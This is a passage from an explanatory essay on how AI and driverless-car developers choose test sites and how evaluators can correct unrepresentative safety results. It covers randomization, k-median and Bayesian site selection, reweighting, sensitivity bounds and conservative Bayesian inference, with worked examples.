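- at least three counties where minorities made up 30 percent or more of the population;
- no more than one department from the same health district;
- no more than one where a health educator with only a bachelor's degree would run the program;
- no more than one department over 150 miles from the research center.

That left 15,177 combinations, about 3 percent, and the researchers picked one at random. If a department dropped out, they planned to draw again from the acceptable combinations that contained the other five. All six agreed to take part.

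This method, called constrained randomization, guarantees balance on the chosen characteristics but not on others. For example, two of the six selected departments had a full-time dietitian, compared with 20 of the 30 willing ones. The departments that never answered the invitation averaged 83 staff, compared with 138 at the willing ones, and no draw from the willing 30 could correct for that difference.

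The distance rule was for convenience, and it made the sample less representative. The published counts imply that 12 of the 30 departments were more than 150 miles away. At most one of them could be chosen, so their average chance of selection was no more than 8 percent, compared with at least 28 percent for the nearer departments. A plain average of the six results would therefore underrepresent distant counties, although Samuel-Hodge and colleagues call the selection unbiased. An evaluator can find each site's exact chance of selection by counting how many acceptable combinations include it, then weight the results accordingly.

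### Choosing a few sites deliberately

When other researchers can study only a few sites, they calculate which ones would be most informative about the rest and choose those, rather than selecting at random.

*k-median selection* picks the k test sites that are closest, in total, to all the sites that matter. If C(j, s) is the largest difference the evaluator thinks possible between the results at sites j and s, the method chooses the set of test sites T that minimizes

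Σ over all s of [the smallest C(j, s) for any j in T]

*Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, no nonrandom choice of sites has a lower worst-case regret than the k-median choice, which minimizes the average distance from each site to the nearest tested one. Regret is the loss from adopting a program where it does harm or rejecting it where it would have helped. The proof requires the possible differences between sites to be large compared with the sampling error at each site. Each decision then relies only on the nearest tested site, because including more distant sites in an average would reduce the noise but could add more bias. Finding the best set can be computationally hard in principle, but a laptop took a few seconds in an application with 41 sites.

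Suppose the evaluator of the 1,000 clinics could guess each group's failure rate well enough to use the differences between those rates as distances, and ignored differences within groups. With one test, the method picks an easy clinic, for a total distance of 300 × 1 + 100 × 5.5 = 850. With two, it picks an easy clinic and a hard one. The easy clinic then represents 900 clinics and the hard one 100, which gives an estimate of 1.05 percent. That is 0.30 points too low, while two clinics drawn at random would typically miss by 1.14 points, but the method has this advantage only if the evaluator knows the distances.

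Egami and Lee's *synthetic purposive sampling* chooses sites that can be averaged to resemble the others. For instance, the average of a clinic with 10 percent complicated visits and one with 30 percent might represent a clinic with 20 percent. Montiel Olea and colleagues describe k-median selection as an extreme case, in which each average includes only one site.

*Bayesian selection* starts from explicit beliefs about how the results at different sites are related. Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, used it to plan trials of a program that teaches migrant workers in South Asia to send money home by phone. Each site was a migration route between a home district and a place of work. For each possible set of test sites, the researchers simulated the results, updated their beliefs, decided which routes should get the program, and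 calculated how much people would benefit. They then chose the set with the highest expected benefit.

The best sites tended to be fairly typical, because their results applied to many others. Tests were most valuable when the researchers were unsure whether the program was worth its cost on many routes. In Bangladesh, the worst pair of sites offered 13 percent of the expected benefit of the best pair. Adding sites didn't always help, because with a fixed budget each extra site left less money for participants. In Bangladesh, the expected benefit began to fall at five or six sites.

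*Worst-case designs* are for evaluators who suspect that the list of candidate sites is itself too favorable. In *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts*, the evaluator names a direction of concern, such as poorer clinics, and a limit on how far real use might differ from the list in that direction. A computer then alternates between finding the population that the current test sites represent worst and choosing better test sites, until it can't improve the worst case.

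### Random sites against optimal ones

Researchers disagree about how well random selection works with few sites. Gechter and colleagues found that one randomly chosen site could provide almost no benefit, and that even several fell well short of their optimal choice. But *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* tested several designs on data from two experiments, one on class sizes in Tennessee and one on small loans in Morocco, and found that some deliberate designs did worse than random choice. The table shows how far each design's estimate was from the true average effect, first when the target population resembled the candidate sites and then when it was much more disadvantaged.

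| Design | Tennessee, similar population (test points) | Tennessee, disadvantaged population | Morocco, similar population (dirhams a year) | Morocco, disadvantaged population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case design | 0.40 | 2.61 | 82 | 1,660 |
| k-median | 0.37 | 8.97 | 84 | 3,611 |
| Synthetic purposive sampling | 1.91 | 7.01 | 244 | 3,771 |
| Strata from cluster analysis | 2.38 | 6.42 | 2,073 | 5,599 |
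| Random within strata | 2.58 | 6.11 | 1,239 | 4,538 |
| Simple random choice | 1.63 | 9.12 | 1,332 | 3,716 |

In Tennessee, simple random choice beat synthetic purposive sampling and both stratified designs when the population was similar, but did worst of all when it was disadvantaged. The worst-case design did much better with the disadvantaged population, but it relied on knowing which way the population would shift, which a real evaluator would have to guess. In Morocco, each deliberate design produced only one set of sites, so some of the good results may be luck, while the figures for the two random designs are averages over 100 draws.

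*AExGym* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested algorithms that instead chose sites one after another as results came in. In a task based on studies of small loans, when the algorithms could use each site only once, they all did worse than treating all sites equally.

The comparison by Gechter and colleagues puts random selection at a disadvantage. They paired random sites with a crude rule that launched the program everywhere if the average result exceeded its cost and nowhere if it didn't. For the optimal sites, they made a separate, carefully updated decision for each route. Some of the gap is therefore due to how the policymaker used the results. They also scored every method by their own beliefs about the program, which makes their method the best by construction.

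The two findings also concern different goals. A company deciding where to sell a product may do better with a few deliberately chosen sites if it understands why results vary. A regulator who wants an overall failure rate and can test 60 sites should draw them at random within strata, because the estimate will be unbiased even if the regulator's theory of what causes failures is wrong. With about six sites, constrained randomization is a reasonable compromise. A developer could manipulate a deliberate design by choosing which characteristics make two clinics "similar", so an outsider should set those characteristics before anyone calculates the best sites.

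### Releasing a system in random order

A developer that plans to release its system in stages can get a representative test by randomizing the order in which sites receive it. Suppose it will install the assistant in all 1,000 clinics, 100 at a time. If it randomly picks 60 easy, 30 middle and 10 hard clinics for each batch, the first batch alone will give an estimate of the overall failure rate with a standard error of about 0.10 points. The clinics still waiting can serve as a comparison group, which they couldn't do if the keenest customers went first. Without randomization, the first sites can be very unrepresentative, as Opower's early utilities and Waymo's early streets were.

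The main drawback of a random installation order is that installers have to travel all over the country instead of working through one city, and eager customers may have to wait behind reluctant ones. Randomizing the order of whole regions would save travel, but ten regions give much less precise results than 100 scattered clinics. A more convenient option is to install the assistant at 100 randomly drawn clinics first and let the company choose the order for the other 900.

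Random order also gives some weak clinics the assistant earlier. That would bring forward some of the largest benefits if the assistant prevents more misses at weak clinics than at strong ones, or harm if it harms patients at weak clinics.

### Testing where harm is likelier

This is the strongest ethical objection to representative testing, and it applies even more to the best allocation, which sends half the tests to the hardest clinics. With 500 visits at each of the 60 clinics, that allocation should lead to about 1,065 failures, compared with 405 under the proportional one. The patients who bear the extra risk are also likely to be those who already get the worst care.

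Those failures don't necessarily mean the test harmed anyone, because staff without the assistant might have missed even more. The ethical question is how much *extra* harm the assistant causes, and answering it requires a comparison group. If the company will sell the assistant to the hardest clinics anyway, skipping them in the test doesn't protect their patients. All 100 clinics would then use it before anyone had measured the risk, and they would have about 3,000 failures over the same number of visits per clinic.

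An evaluator can reduce the danger by starting in shadow mode, having a doctor review the advice, and setting a rule in advance for stopping the test. The doctor's review would also lower the failure rate, so the evaluator should record the errors the doctor caught as well as those that reached patients. Replaying logged chatbot conversations puts no user at risk, so there is little reason to leave out the hard ones. Driverless cars are harder to test safely because pedestrians near a dangerous junction never agreed to take part. A company should use simulations and a safety driver there first.

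Sometimes testing at the hardest sites is unacceptable whatever safeguards are used. The developer should then exclude those sites from its safety claim and not sell the system for use there.

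## What can be inferred from unrepresentative tests

Few published safety figures come from randomly chosen sites. A buyer or regulator usually has to work with results from sites that suited the developer, but can sometimes correct those results.

### Reweighting

Suppose the developer tested the diagnostic assistant mostly at well-staffed clinics, and a health ministry wants to estimate its failure rate nationally. The ministry can reweight the results in four steps:

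1. Sort the test visits into kinds with different failure rates, here visits to well-staffed and short-staffed clinics.
2. Calculate the failure rate for each kind.
3. Find each kind's share of visits nationally, from a source other than the test.
4. Multiply each failure rate by its national share and add the results.

| Clinics | Share of test visits | Share of national visits | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
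| Well-staffed | 80% | 50% | 1% |
| Short-staffed | 20% | 50% | 4% |

The test's overall failure rate is 1.6 percent, and the reweighted rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 percent. The ministry didn't need to know how likely any clinic was to be selected.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because each short-staffed visit counts four times as much as each well-staffed one. By a standard formula, 1,000 visits with these weights are about as informative as 640 equally weighted ones.

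The method relies on Allcott's conditions of external unconfoundedness and external overlap. It can fail if a factor missing from the weights affects both which clinics get tested and how often the assistant fails, or if the developer never tested some kind of clinic.

### A cause missing from the weights

Suppose the assistant also fails more often where the internet is unreliable.

| Clinics | Failure rate, reliable internet | Failure rate, unreliable internet |
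|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| Short-staffed | 3.5% | 8.5% |

In both staffing groups, 90 percent of test visits had reliable internet, compared with only half of visits nationally. The true national rate is then 3.9 percent. Reweighting by staffing alone raises the estimate from 1.6 to 2.5 percent, which closes about two fifths of the gap. Testing more clinics chosen in the same way wouldn't close the rest.

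### A kind of use that nobody tested

Suppose the assistant has no failures in 3,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate is r, the chance of passing all of them is (1 − r)^3000, which falls to 5 percent when r is about 0.1 percent. That rate is the 95 percent upper confidence bound on r, and by the *rule of three* it is roughly three divided by the number of tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95 percent confidence in such a bound means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing every test.

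The bound covers only the kinds of use in the test. Suppose 10 percent of real visits are in a language that nobody spoke at the test clinics. With no further assumption, the assistant could fail in all of them, so the overall bound is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.1%

The test results can't rule out that the system fails every time in the missing language, though nobody expects that. Three million more tests in the original languages would lower the upper bound on the overall failure rate only to 10.0 percent. If 300 tests in the missing language also produced no failures, the bound would drop to about 0.1 percent, because a system with a higher overall failure rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 3,300 tests.

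If nobody can run those tests, the ministry needs other evidence about the missing language. For example, if it could justify assuming that the assistant fails in at most 5 percent of visits in that language, the bound on the overall failure rate would be about 0.6 percent.

### Worst-case bounds

A similar calculation helps when the developer recorded internet quality in the test but the ministry has no national figures for it. Assuming that every clinic has the worse connection gives 0.5 × 2.8 + 0.5 × 8.5 = 5.65 percent, and assuming that every clinic has the better one gives 2.15 percent. If the ministry learns that half of all visits have reliable internet, but not how this relates to staffing, the range narrows to 3.15 to 4.65 percent.

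Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, developed a more general version. It requires full data on at least one cause of selection in the target population, plus averages and variances for the other variables. Their method uses those summaries to guess which other variables influenced selection. The bound is then the average, over patients in the test, of

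w × φ × loss

The loss is the penalty for the model's error on that patient. The weight w corrects for the causes of selection that have full data, as in ordinary reweighting, and the factor φ allows for the remaining causes. It compares how common the patient's features and outcome could be under the least favorable value of those remaining causes with how common they are in the test. Because the method picks that value separately for each combination of features and outcome, the bound can be higher than any real population could produce.

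Liu and colleagues tested the bound on 255,612 participants in All of Us, an American health research program. They simulated biased selection by characteristics such as income and insurance, trained models on the selected patients to predict illnesses, and compared each bound with the true loss among all the participants. The bound was high enough in 97 percent of cases, while the next best method, reweighting by the known causes of selection, gave a high enough estimate in 82 percent. (They counted estimates that were very slightly too low as high enough.)

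That comparison favors the bound, because even an unbiased estimate would often fall slightly below the truth. On average, the reweighted estimates were 0.01 too low, while the bound was 0.06 too high. These figures are in log loss, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to what happened, so they can't be converted into failure rates. The researchers kept only prediction tasks in which selection raised the loss by at least 0.03.

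Liu and colleagues then tested their bound on real selection, using patients from one American hospital to forecast how well models would work in the All of Us research program. For high blood pressure and diabetes, where they could check the forecast, the bound closely matched the true loss. But it can be too low when there are few patients or when selection is very strong. In some simulations with continuous measurements, it underestimated the loss as much as simpler methods did.

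### Sensitivity analysis

If nobody recorded internet quality even in the test, the ministry can ask how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to change its decision. Suppose that, among clinics with similar staffing, visits where the assistant succeeds were up to G times as likely to enter the test as visits where it fails. Then the true odds of failure (failures divided by successes) are at most G times the odds in the test. In the example, the national failure rate could be as high as 3.7 percent if G is 1.5, 4.8 percent if G is 2, and 7.0 percent if G is 3.

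The ministry can't determine G from the data. Liu and colleagues object that analysts often choose such limits arbitrarily and can end up with bounds too loose to be useful. The ministry can use the effect of a recorded cause as a guide. Differences in staffing alone made successful visits about 1.6 times as likely as failed ones to enter the test. If the ministry thinks that no unrecorded cause matters more than staffing, it can set G at 1.6, which gives an upper limit of 3.9 percent.

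The ministry can also work backward from the failure rate at which it would reject the assistant. If that rate is 5 percent, G would have to be slightly more than 2 to change the ministry's decision. Clinicians who know the clinics can then judge whether a G that large is plausible.

### When outcomes are missing too

A developer may not learn the outcome of every visit in its own test. It can discover that the assistant missed a heart problem only if someone ordered the right blood test, and doctors order these more often for some patients than for others. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

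Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for selective labels and a different mix of patients at once. They use patients with known outcomes to predict the model's error for each type of patient, and average those predictions over patients at the new hospital. They then add a weighted average of how far the predictions were off for the patients with known outcomes. The estimate's error depends on the inaccuracy of the predictions multiplied by the inaccuracy of the weights, so if one is very accurate, the other can be less so.

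The researchers tried this on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others with different mixes of age and ethnicity. They used real patients but simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true error. Older patients had a higher risk and were less likely to have a recorded outcome.

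The combined method had the least bias at all three hospitals. Its typical error, which also includes random variation, was similar to that of one simpler method at two of the hospitals, and the results at the third were too uncertain to show which method did best. Ulichney and Coston plot these errors without giving numbers. They also used real laboratory results. The correction sometimes changed the estimated error considerably in those tests, but nobody knows the true error because many patients never had the laboratory test.

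The method assumes that the recorded features explain who gets tested. When the researchers simulated an unrecorded cause of both testing and outcomes, every method became more biased as that cause grew stronger.

### Unrepresentative human raters

Developers often measure a language model's safety by asking people to rate its responses, which raises a related problem. Paid raters may be younger than the product's users, and some may skip the most disturbing conversations. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar two-part correction, along with ratings from an AI model asked to rate responses as a person of a given age, sex or background might.

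The researchers tested the method on two partly simulated data sets. PRISM had 1,000 real conversations, with an AI model's ratings of helpfulness from 1 to 100 standing in for human ones. DICES had 300 conversations with real human ratings of harmfulness from 1 to 4. For each, they made the raters and conversations unrepresentative and tried to recover the true average rating.

| Method | PRISM: average error | PRISM: 95% intervals containing the truth | DICES: average error | DICES: 95% intervals containing the truth |
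|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of human ratings | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Reweighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| AI ratings alone | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Two-part correction | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

Reweighting alone did worse than no correction on both data sets. Conversations differ in so many ways that the weights are hard to estimate, and a few very large weights can badly distort the result. The two-part correction did much better, though its intervals for DICES still excluded the true value about three times as often as they should have.

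Guerdan and colleagues assume that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate a given response the same way in both populations. That assumption could fail if the data don't include occupation, because a nurse and an office worker of the same age and sex may disagree about whether medical advice is dangerous.

### Using what engineers already know

Driverless-car engineers have some evidence about safety before road tests begin. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the test results, but it normally requires a *prior*, a full probability distribution over possible failure rates, set before the test. When failures are rare, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few engineers could justify every detail of one.

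*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to driverless cars, an assessor states only the lowest possible failure rate and a probability, θ, that the actual rate is at or below an engineering goal, ε. The lowest possible rate is above zero because tires and engines sometimes fail. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those statements gives the least confidence in the car after the test.

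The value of θ could come from simulations, from the record of similar systems, or from checks on a simple safety system that can stop the car without using machine learning. If the car then drives n miles without a failure, the confidence that its failure rate is no higher than an acceptable limit, p, is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose the limit is one crash per million miles and the goal is one per 10 million. The rule of three requires about 3 million crash-free miles for 95 percent confidence. With the Bayesian method, 0.8 million are enough if engineers were already 90 percent confident of meeting the goal, and 1.7 million if they were 80 percent confident. If they were only 50 percent confident, they would need 3.3 million, so weak prior knowledge is no help. (The two kinds of confidence also mean different things, since only the Bayesian kind is a probability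 that the car is safe enough.)

The method can also handle a few failures, but Zhao and colleagues accept that some safety targets are too strict to verify by driving. If the limit and the goal were both 100 times lower, the car would need 100 times as many miles. The calculation assumes each mile is independent, which is doubtful when every car runs the same software and can make the same mistake, as Waymo's cars did on freeways.

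When a system moves to a less demanding environment, Zhao and colleagues treat its failure rates before and after the move as two unknowns and use partial knowledge of how they are related. A simplified example shows why that knowledge matters. Suppose an assessor tests a car and is then 95 percent confident that it is safe enough on the old roads and 90 percent confident that its failure rate is no higher on the new ones. The 5 percent and 10 percent doubts could add up, so the assessor's confidence that the car is safe enough on the new roads could be as low as 85 percent.

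The 90 percent is hard to justify because an assessor would need evidence that the new roads are easier for the system. Waymo's trouble on freeways suggests that roads that are easier for human drivers may not be.

### Dangerous scenarios and ordinary miles

Driverless-car companies also test deliberately difficult scenarios, often in simulation. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares this with driving ordinary miles as a way to find and fix faults, and concludes that neither is always better.

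Suppose a car has one fault, which makes it fail 1 percent of the time in one type of scenario. The company can run 1,000 tests, either divided equally among ten scenario types or drawn at random from ordinary driving.

| Share of ordinary driving in which the fault could appear | Chance of finding it with scenario tests | Chance of finding it with ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 10% |
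| 40% | 63% | 98% |

Scenario tests are better at finding the fault in the rare situation, but fixing the fault in the common situation prevents 40 times as many failures. The 2025 paper cites a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A company could fix many such faults and hardly improve safety, although a very rare fault may still be worth fixing if it could kill someone.

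Scenario tests can also provide an overall failure rate if the tester weights the results for each scenario type by its share of real driving and corrects for having picked unusually hard cases within each type. Without the weighting and correction, a long list of passed scenarios doesn't show how often the car will fail on the road.

### What a developer should publish

Outsiders can make these corrections only if the developer publishes more than an overall failure rate. The most useful information would be:

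- The number of sites, uses and failures for each *combination* of important characteristics, such as short-staffed clinics with unreliable internet. Separate tables for staffing and internet wouldn't reveal the 8.5 percent failure rate where both problems occur.
- How the developer found the sites, how many it approached, how many refused, and any known selection chances.
- The kinds of use it didn't test, with its best estimate of how common they are.
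- How it decided which outcomes to check, and how many it never learned.
- For scenario tests and difficult prompts, how it generated the cases and how often each type occurs in real use.
- Any prior evidence it relies on, which it should record before the test begins.

Some of these tables could identify a patient or a clinic if the numbers are small. In that case, the developer could give the full data to a regulator or auditor and publish results only for broader groups. It should also publish its corrected forecast before release so that others can compare it with what happens, as OpenAI did with its ChatGPT forecasts.

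Buyers also need information about their own conditions. A rural clinic can't reweight even the best-documented test until it has counted its complicated visits and recorded how often its connection fails.
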